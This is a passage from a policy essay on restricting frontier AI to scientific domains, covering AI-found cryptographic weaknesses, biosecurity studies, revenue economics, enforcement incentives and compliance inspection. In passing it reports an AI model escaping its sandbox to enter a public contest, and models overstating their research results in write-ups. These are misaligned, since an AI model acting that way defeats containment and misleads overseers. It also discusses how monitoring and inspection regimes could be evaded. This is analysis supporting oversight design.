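But within five weeks, people had used the refutation to attack a kind of encryption. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 experts (Tangermann, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, 2026). A laboratory that permitted only pure mathematics would probably have approved work on 3-SAT without hesitation.

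### The lattice results

CIRG's assessment mainly concerns four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some encryption relies on how hard it is to find the grid point nearest to a given position. Cryptographers hope such systems will withstand quantum computers, which could break most older public-key encryption if engineers can build them large enough. NIST, the American standards agency, has based several new standards on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient.

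Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. If *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the attack takes roughly *n*^(log *n*) steps. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, that is 2^64 steps when *n* is 256 and 2^100 when *n* is 1,024. An attack taking 2^(*n*/2) steps would go from 2^128 to 2^512 over the same range. Making the components larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

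In practice the constants are enormous. CIRG used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, and found that breaking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations, but still far more than anyone can perform. The current standards also reach higher security levels by adding components, while keeping *n* at 256.

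Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use these standards to do nothing for now, because the risk of making a mistake in a hurried change is greater. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. CIRG agrees that the attack doesn't break them but expects somebody to improve the attack soon. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support and designing systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly.

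Anthropic shared the results with several members of the panel on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. It also reported that it had tried and failed to find a better attack on the mainstream systems using ordinary computers, or a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers the second failure, together with the supporting papers, meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A powerful AI's failure to break a system is useful to everyone who depends on that system, so banning AI from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption, would also remove a source of safety.

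### Attacks that reach real systems

An earlier finding shows how well this can work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a new NIST standard. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness, working largely on its own for about 60 hours. Recovering a secret key for the smallest test version now takes about 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, or 67 million times fewer. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, before making the attack public, and they have since withdrawn the scheme, according to Birch. No production system was using it yet.

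In November, Google DeepMind announced findings that affect some systems still in use. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's agents worked with cryptographers and found ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys, with less computation than before. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. American standards stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit keys after 2013, so the discovery mostly threatens organisations that never replaced old equipment.

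The discoveries with the largest consequences are still secret. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' assurance that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

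Both companies reported the findings to the American government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, reports that the government's announcement led to a sharp fall in bitcoin's price and prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their own changes.

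Releasing only checked proofs would not have prevented any of this, because a valid proof can describe an attack. Encryption is also harder to repair than most software, because even after an organisation replaces a weak method, anyone who recorded its earlier messages may still be able to read them.

Secrecy gives defenders time to make these changes, but probably not much. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third may too, and it may not tell anyone. Soghoian (2026) also objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the public and most cryptographers have had to guess which systems are at risk. Some experts suspect a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption, but neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this. Soghoian worries that panicked organisations will rush upgrades that take important systems offline.

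The government has responded by restricting AI research in cryptography, a branch of mathematics, which is one of the fields where science-only proposals would put AI. According to Reuters's sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to get a first look at important findings. If it gets that first look, an agency that spies on other people's messages would learn of new weaknesses before the people they affect.

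### Evidence from biology

Biological discoveries could do much more harm than broken encryption, but they also take more physical work to use. AI can already produce biological designs that work. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses may one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. They can't infect people, and their genomes are among the smallest known, so the experiment doesn't show that AI could design a dangerous human virus.

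The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes, tried to prevent this by excluding from its training data every virus that infects animals, plants or other complex organisms. Nielsen reports that the model is extremely bad at generating viruses that infect people. But its developers released it openly and warned that further training might undo the protection. Nielsen thinks such retraining would be quick and easy, and that companies have a strong reason to do it because gene therapies need viruses that can enter human cells. The protection from text filtering in *Deep Ignorance* survived a fair amount of retraining, so safeguards of this kind may vary in strength, but anyone with a copy of the model can keep trying to remove them.

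Most large companies that make DNA to order provide another check by comparing orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins. Screening software missed many of the new versions, but after its developers updated it, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team didn't make any of the proteins, warned the screening companies before publishing, and placed the sensitive details under controlled access. The study supports both sides of the argument, because AI produced designs that screening missed and developers then fixed most of the problem. But many countries don't require screening, so it still depends on companies choosing to do it.

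The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. Participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks chosen to represent skills needed to produce a virus.

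About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could also have been due to chance.

The percentages correspond to only four or five people in each group. By a standard rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chance of finishing by three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, and it didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists. The results suggest that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners, but they provide little reassurance about a science-first laboratory, where experts with good equipment would use the strongest models to look for things nobody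 knows yet.

### Slower sciences

In materials science, the worst surprises have tended to come from products that people used for decades. Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants, and nobody realised until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Making and selling them involved many human steps, but none of the thousands of people who took part knew what to look for.

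An AI that invented materials faster could leave less time to discover such effects. It might also help find them, since the laboratory could ask it to predict what each new substance would do in the atmosphere or the body. Either way, regulators would usually have years to act before a new material became widespread. Explosives and poisons are exceptions, because a small amount can do harm immediately.

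Astronomy is safer still, but not perfectly safe. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. That would require a large space programme and probably years of preparation, which other countries would have a good chance of noticing. Most astronomy, such as classifying galaxies or measuring the ages of stars, has no comparable use.

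### Does AI research count as science?

A science-only rule has to specify whether AI research is permitted, because a laboratory could otherwise use its best model to build a stronger one. The benefit lost by excluding AI research depends partly on how good AI already is at it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, and they could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

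Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. The test suggests that AI could not yet replace the researchers who come up with important new training methods. But it covers only one method, and AI doesn't have to match the best human ideas to speed up research. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox to enter a public contest had found a training method good enough for other contestants to adopt.

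Even if AI research were excluded by name, work classed under other fields could still speed up AI development. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, found a way to do some of the matrix multiplication used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by about 1%. Nielsen mentions AlphaChip, another DeepMind system, which has helped design several generations of Google's AI chips. A regulator could reasonably have classed the AlphaEvolve project as mathematics and AlphaChip as engineering.

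One option is to permit a short list of fields and exclude any project whose main purpose is to improve AI. This would block the most direct route to better AI, but not a theorem that turned out years later to be useful for training. A stricter rule could also forbid AI developers from using such results without approval. But once a faster algorithm is published, it is hard to stop a developer in another country from using it.

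### What happens to the mathematicians

A discovery that is harmless to the public can still damage its own field. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark when its goal is understanding.

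Younger mathematicians also fear for their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The survey measured expectations, not lost jobs, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. But almost all the responses came before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the mood may have worsened since.

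Supporters of domain restriction may accept this in order to protect other workers, since there are far fewer mathematicians than office workers. But the restriction would discourage the people it relies on to notice that a theorem about 3-SAT threatens encryption, or to judge whether an attack on lattices is practical. If young mathematicians leave, laboratories will increasingly have to ask AI which of its own discoveries are dangerous.

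### Six fields compared

The table applies the three conditions for a remote domain to the fields that a science-only rule might permit.

| Field | Does the work need little knowledge of people? | Can others check the results independently? | Must people take many steps before a result affects the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker, once experts agree on the formal statement | Usually, but a theorem can lead to new attacks on encryption within weeks |
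| Cryptanalysis | Yes, for attacks on the mathematics | Yes, by running the attack or checking its proof | No. A practical attack may need only a computer |
| Astronomy | Yes | Mostly, with other telescopes, though some events happen only once | Yes |
| Materials | Yes | Yes, but someone has to make and test each material, and slow harms can take decades to appear | Usually, except for explosives and poisons |
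| Biology | Mostly, since knowing how bodies work is not human modelling | Yes, but laboratory tests and clinical trials are slow | Many for a medicine, but far fewer for a pathogen |
| AI research | Often not, because most leading models learn from human writing | Partly. Others can repeat an experiment, but it is hard to test whether a new model is safe | No. A developer can use a better method in its next training run |

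## Would a science-only rule survive economic pressure?

A science-only rule would stop AI companies from selling most of what they now sell, even if the list of permitted fields were well chosen. The more money companies could make outside science, the harder governments would have to work to keep the rule in place.

### How much of AI's value lies outside research

Several AI executives, including Hassabis and Amodei, expect research to be the main way AI makes people better off. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that this is very likely wrong. US labour productivity, the value produced per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to public and private research and development (R&D). About half came from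 capital deepening (more equipment per worker). Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

Spending is also much higher outside research. Americans invest about $5 trillion a year in capital and about $1 trillion in private research, and employers spend about 20 times as much in total on ordinary labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 10% more labour would raise output by about 6%, while 10% more research would raise it by a little over 1%. If they instead assume that research causes all the growth not due to labour or capital, the estimate for research rises to about 3%, half the effect of labour.

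Companies also capture little of the value their research creates. A firm can charge clients for an AI bookkeeper that does work they would otherwise pay a person to do, but it can't charge people for using a theorem its AI proved. If it invents a drug, it has to publish the details to get a patent, which lasts about 20 years. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations. So even if scientific AI were worth far more to society than AI bookkeeping, a company might still make more money from bookkeeping.

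One reply is that productivity figures leave out most of the value of good health. In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel (2006) estimated that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to present and future Americans. Most of that is the value people place on living longer, which output per hour does not measure. This is a good answer to the claim that broad automation matters more to society, but the company that found the cure would collect only a small part of the $50 trillion.

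Research might also be one of the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Researchers are expensive, so even an AI that costs a lot to run may be cheaper. A research project can succeed despite many bad ideas if one is very good, whereas a payroll system has to be right every month. Erdil and Barnett reply that most research involves much more than reasoning. They judged that of 14 tasks medical scientists do, only six, such as writing papers and grant applications, need nothing but abstract reasoning. Only one of the six was among the five most important tasks. The evidence from 2026 supports each side in a different field. AI now proves famous theorems, but medical research still needs people to prepare tissue samples and treat patients in trials.

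A third reply is that governments have a reason to fund scientific AI that no company would find profitable. A faster chip or a way to break an enemy's codes may add little to a country's output but still decide a conflict. However, governments would probably keep much of this work secret, and it is the kind of science that worries Nielsen most.

### Where the money comes from now

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI companies would make more money by automating ordinary office work than by building brilliant assistants for biologists. Anthropic's finances fit that prediction so far. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). By the end of October, its sales were running at about $81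 billion a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) describes mostly business customers. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million. The Fortune 500 customers still spend less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic, so sales could grow a great deal, which would make a science-only rule more expensive to obey. Programming is a large part of the business. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the annualised revenue of Claude Code at more than $2.5 billion early in the year.

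None of these figures separates research from other work, and some of the customers are surely drug companies and engineering firms. National statistics also include some software development in R&D. A broad definition of science could therefore preserve part of the revenue, but if it included most programming, the rule would restrict very little.

A company that reserved its new models for science could not support itself for long by selling its old ones. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If a company could sell only its existing models, its sales would probably start to fall within months, at least while any competitor could still offer newer ones.

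Companies that work only on science are far smaller. The table shows roughly how much four of them had raised from investors by the end of 2025.

| Company | Field | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design, building on AlphaFold | $600 million |
| Lila Sciences | Automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials | $550 million |
| Periodic Labs | Physics and new materials | $300 million |
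| Harmonic | Mathematics, with proofs checked in Lean | $295 million |

Together that is about $1.75 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a single share sale in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The science companies have had another year to raise money, so the comparison is a little unfair, but they would have had to raise more than 40 times as much to catch up.

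The difference in revenue is probably even larger. In January 2024, Isomorphic signed agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid it $82.5 million upfront and could pay nearly $3 billion more if the work succeeds. Anthropic, which doesn't have to wait for clinical trials to earn revenue, takes in $82.5 million about every 11 hours at its third-quarter rate.

### Why research pays slowly

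The economist Benjamin Jones has worked out how much AI could speed up research when parts of the work still need people. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the answer depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold up the whole project. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the tasks at almost no cost. In his model, a fixed research budget then buys at most

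(1 / (1 − *s*))^*k*

times as much progress as it would with human researchers alone. The exponent *k* is 1 if every step is strictly necessary, and larger if doing more of one step can partly make up for doing less of another.

If AI does half of the tasks, progress at most doubles when *k* is 1 and quadruples when *k* is 2. If it does 90%, the limits are 10 times and 100 times, respectively. A more intelligent AI can't exceed these limits unless it also takes over some of the remaining tasks. In drug development, those include giving the drug to patients and waiting to see what happens.

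Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how long such drugs can take to reach patients. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to choosing the molecule, which it did in early 2021. In 2025, the company published encouraging results from a 71-patient trial, but it still had to run a larger one before regulators could approve the drug. If approval comes around 2030, the whole process will have taken ten or eleven years. Even if AI had designed the molecule instantly, the process would have been only about a seventh shorter.

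Jones's model implies the same problem in other laboratory sciences. Suppose AI lets a chemist propose ten times as many new materials, but the laboratory can still make and test only 20 a month. Using AI to pick the most promising 20 helps, but most proposals will join a growing queue.

Mathematics avoids most of these delays because a proof checker can finish within hours, but hardly anyone pays for theorems. Drug companies do pay, but they wait years to find out whether a drug works. An investor who wants a quick return would find selling software to banks more attractive than either field.

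### Who would pay for the computing

Anthropic expects its customers to cover the computing it has committed to pay for. EconoTimes puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $452 billion due by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. If American companies spent 5% of their private research budgets on AI, the whole industry would receive $50 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic alone has promised to pay each year.

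A laboratory that only did science could manage with much less, because it would not have to serve millions of customers. Training a model up to Aguirre's proposed cap on total computation, 10^27 FLOP, would take about 700 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $1.4 billion, roughly what CERN spends in a year. Experiments, salaries and running the finished model could cost several times as much, but a group of rich countries could still afford it. Frontier AI for science could therefore survive the loss of the commercial market, but governments would have to agree to fund it and keep funding it through years with few results.

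So far, American public funding for AI in science has been much smaller. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to link the computers and data of the national laboratories with AI. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. A month later, the Department of Energy announced about $320 million in funding, enough to cover Anthropic's computing commitments for about a day. The programme works with companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which could build their models partly because other customers pay for them.

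Private money could come from a company with another source of income. Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which makes most of its money from advertising. A science-only rule might therefore favor Alphabet over Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no comparable business outside AI. Leaving the field to one of the largest AI companies would conflict with the rule's aim of limiting their power.

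A science-only rule would be hardest on companies that had already signed contracts. Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay only for what they use, while Anthropic owes minimum payments however little computing it needs. Some of its contracts are more flexible. For example, either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel a computing deal worth up to $120.5 billion with 90 days' notice. But if the rule came suddenly, Anthropic would still owe money that it had no way of earning. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would suffer too, because they invest in Anthropic, sell it computing and host nearly half of its sales. They would all have strong reasons to lobby against the rule. A government would face less opposition if it acted before companies had signed such contracts.

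### Two companies and a fine

A company subject to the rule could also break it. Suppose companies A and B have agreed to sell AI only for science, but either could secretly sell it to other businesses as well. The profits below are made up, in billions of dollars a year, and leave out any penalty.

| | B obeys | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 3, B earns 15 |
| A cheats | A earns 15, B earns 3 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

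A company that obeys while the other cheats earns less than before, because its competitor can pay more for researchers and chips. If A expects B to obey, it gains 10 by cheating. If it expects B to cheat, it gains 6. To be sure of keeping A honest, the rule therefore has to satisfy

*p* × *F* > 10,

where *p* is the chance each year that inspectors catch a company that cheats and *F* is the penalty. With a penalty of $20 billion, they have to catch more than half of all cheats each year. If they catch only 20%, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion. The reason is simple enough: a company with a 20% chance of getting caught each year can expect to cheat for about five years, and would make an extra $50 billion in that time.

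A penalty that large could be more than the company is worth, and a bankrupt company can't pay it. This is partly why Aguirre wants criminal liability in some cases. Governments could threaten executives with prison or take away the company's licence. They could also rely on B to report A, since B loses $2 billion a year when A cheats alone. But this works only while B obeys the rule, because if both companies cheat, both earn more than if both had obeyed, and neither wants an inspection.

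Customers could also break the rule by paying for scientific work and using the model for something else. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its sales for the first nine months. A seller has little financial reason to look hard for such customers.

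Suppose company C, in a country that has not adopted the rule, sells AI for every purpose and attracts researchers from A and B. A's income from science then falls from $5 billion to, say, $3 billion. A now has less reason to cheat in secret, because C already has most of the customers. Cheating might bring in only another $4 billion, and a 50% chance of a $20 billion fine would easily deter it. But if A moved to C's country, it could earn perhaps $8 billion legally. It could also truthfully tell its own government that it was losing business to a foreign rival because of the rule, while people everywhere used advanced AI anyway. Companies would then be more likely to move abroad or get the rule repealed than to cheat in secret.

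Company C is plausible. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Governments could keep C's services out of their own markets and try to deny it advanced chips. These measures would help A and B more at home than in the rest of the world.

Downloadable models are even harder to control because people can run them without a seller. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that scored higher in one independent comparison. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November. Suppose 10,000 employers could each gain $1 million a year by running such a model for forbidden work. To make this unprofitable with a $10 million fine, inspectors would have to catch more than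 10% of them, or over 1,000 employers a year, instead of watching two companies.

A science-only rule adopted after model weights were released could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. It could still restrict more capable models, which would be worth doing if the danger grows with capability. Each new release of weights would raise the capability level above which the rule could have an effect.

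### Restraint under competition

Companies sometimes give up money for safety. Amodei writes that his company, Anthropic, has done this many times, although he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. Shareholders therefore could not easily force Anthropic to abandon a science-only policy. But it could still lose customers, and it would still have to pay its suppliers.

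Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would do little on its own to slow down beyond admitting outside evaluators. He also notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. A science-only rule would probably have to exclude that research. A month later, Anthropic announced its training delay and 14-day wait, which was more than he had expected it to do alone.

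However, Lifland and his colleagues forecast only a small effect on AI progress, a median setback of two or three days from the training delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, a company would keep doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both forecasts use the same model of AI research, so they could share its mistakes.

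If the forecasts are about right, Anthropic showed that a leading company will accept a short delay that barely affects its position. That is not much evidence about whether it would stop selling to banks and software firms indefinitely. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

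Companies that try to agree on restraint among themselves also risk breaking antitrust law. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down after Amodei called for cooperation on 12 September and the heads of the other three publicly supported him. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

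The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone but object to what they call the "shortcut" of doing it by agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). As evidence of earlier coordination, the plaintiffs cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies gave "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development as their reason for wanting an agreement.

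These are allegations, and public support for an idea falls short of a binding deal. But an agreement to sell only to scientists would be much easier to challenge, because ordinary subscribers would lose the product completely. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, while Altman thought companies could start without one. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for legislation or an antitrust exemption, so a law would avoid the problem. At the time, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

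### When people held back profitable technologies

Countries have sometimes given up a profitable technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out CFCs, and they have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances the treaty covers. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes to sell instead. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made staying out less attractive, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Some factories in eastern China later made CFCs illegally, but emissions fell after scientists detected the gas in the atmosphere and the authorities acted.

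AI has only some of these advantages. A few companies build the strongest models, and governments could restrict trade with countries that refused to join. But a company that gave up general-purpose AI would have nothing equally profitable to sell. AlphaFold can replace a general-purpose model for predicting protein shapes, but not for writing a bank's software.

The United States had less success when it tried to set an example with nuclear fuel. In 1977, President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing, which recovers plutonium from used fuel, because others might use the plutonium in weapons. Britain, France and Japan carried on reprocessing, and President Reagan lifted the American restriction in 1981. American companies still didn't return to it, mainly because it made little economic sense. Poor profits kept them out for longer than the policy did, and companies that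 sell general-purpose AI have no such financial reason to hold back.

European restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted much longer, even though farmers in the Americas profit from growing them. Many European voters dislike the crops, and politicians gain little by overruling them. But European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported genetically modified soya. A country could probably keep a popular restriction on AI for decades too, while its companies bought the results of unrestricted AI from abroad.

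Antarctica comes closest to being a place reserved for science. Twelve countries signed a treaty in 1959 that limits it to peaceful purposes and protects scientific research, and a later agreement bans mining there except for research. Both have held, but there has been little economic pressure to break them, because mining under the ice would be extremely expensive. The rules are looser where people can make money more easily. Tourists visit in large numbers, and ships catch krill offshore.

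Whaling shows how a profitable activity can continue under an exception for science. An international moratorium banned commercial whaling from 1986, but the whaling treaty let governments issue permits to kill whales for research. Japan issued them and sold the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, and in 2014 the court found that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers from it. Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

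An AI company could likewise describe a commercial project as research and keep it going for years while lawyers argued. Even so, whalers kill far fewer whales than they did before the moratorium, so a rule with a loophole can still do a lot of good. But one violation could do more damage in AI than in whaling, because whalers have to hunt each animal separately, while one AI model can do forbidden work for millions of customers at once.

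## Could anyone verify that AI is used only for science?

Penalties deter cheating only if inspectors have a fair chance of noticing it. To check a science-only rule, they could examine a model's training data, its abilities, the jobs a data centre runs, or whatever leaves the building. Training data matters most for something like STEM AI. Science-first use doesn't restrict a model's knowledge, so inspectors would mainly need to check the jobs.

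*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how such inspections might work. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company's declared computing is what the company claims and obeys the rules, and that the company has no large amount of undeclared computing. An inspection system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a company that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely.

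### What the model learned from

An inspector could check training data by repeating small parts of the training. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The check would go roughly like this:

1. The developer declares the training code and data, and hands over a digital fingerprint of each saved copy. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but it will stop matching if anyone alters the file.
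2. After the run, the inspector picks a few intervals between saved copies at random.
3. For each interval, a computer that both sides trust loads the earlier copy, trains it on the declared data and compares the result with the later copy.
4. Software sorts the declared data by subject, and the inspector reviews anything that doesn't look like science.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 20 of them, using 2% of the original compute. If the developer has misdescribed the data in 10% of the intervals, the inspector has an 88% chance of repeating at least one of those. If the developer has misdescribed only 1%, the chance falls to 18%. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 1% is 100 billion tokens, and a model could learn a great deal about people from that much human writing.

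Baker and colleagues aim for methods that can confirm a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. That standard is poorly suited to STEM AI, because developers would have to keep out nearly all information about people. Researchers also still need good ways to detect code or data designed to fool a partial re-run. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors must decide how close a match has to be.

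### What the model can do

AI companies and government institutes already test finished models routinely. Inspection adds a problem of trust, because the company doesn't want to hand over its weights and the inspector doesn't want the company to see the questions. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, could protect both:

1. The two sides examine a testing program and agree to use it.
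2. The company supplies the model and the inspector supplies the questions, encrypted so that only this program on particular chips can read them.
3. The program runs the test and releases only a short result, such as a pass or a fail.
4. The chip adds a digital signature, which lets the inspector confirm that the agreed program produced the result.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, so rival governments could not yet rely on them.

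Capability tests can show that a supposedly narrow model has broad abilities, but low scores are weak evidence that it is narrow. The tests would add almost nothing under science-first use, because a general-purpose model is already known to be capable of non-scientific work, such as writing contracts.

### What the data centre runs

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for companies to show how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable. Inspectors could adapt much of it to a science-only rule:

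1. The company logs every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research, the log includes the code and data.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some projects chosen at random.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips. Baker and colleagues aim to catch activities that use thousands of chips for months, so an error of that size could hide such an activity.

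The categories would also have to separate scientific work from other work. Dean and Larsen count all work for customers together, whether the customer is a biologist or a bank. The company keeps no transcripts for some customers because it has agreed not to store what they send. For those customers, an inspector could see from the log which model ran and for whom, but not what it did.

Nobody could review every job, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose a share *q* of the jobs is off-domain, a reviewer recognises a share *r* of those, and the inspector checks *n* jobs. Then

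P(finding at least one) = 1 − (1 − *qr*)^*n*.

If 1% of the jobs are off-domain and the reviewer recognises half of them, checking a sample of 500 gives a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are off-domain, the chance falls to 22%, and the reviewer would need to check about 5,000 jobs to bring it back to 92%.

The number of jobs a data centre runs barely affects these chances, but the same percentage of forbidden work amounts to more requests at a larger one. At the laboratory in the earlier example, which handles 20,000 requests a day, 0.1% is 20 requests. At a data centre that handles 10 million a day, it is 10,000, enough to support a business.

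Reviewers will also raise false alarms. Suppose they mistake 2% of legitimate jobs for off-domain ones. In a sample of 500 that contains five off-domain jobs, they would flag two or three of those and about ten legitimate ones. They would have to look more closely at every flagged job before accusing anyone.

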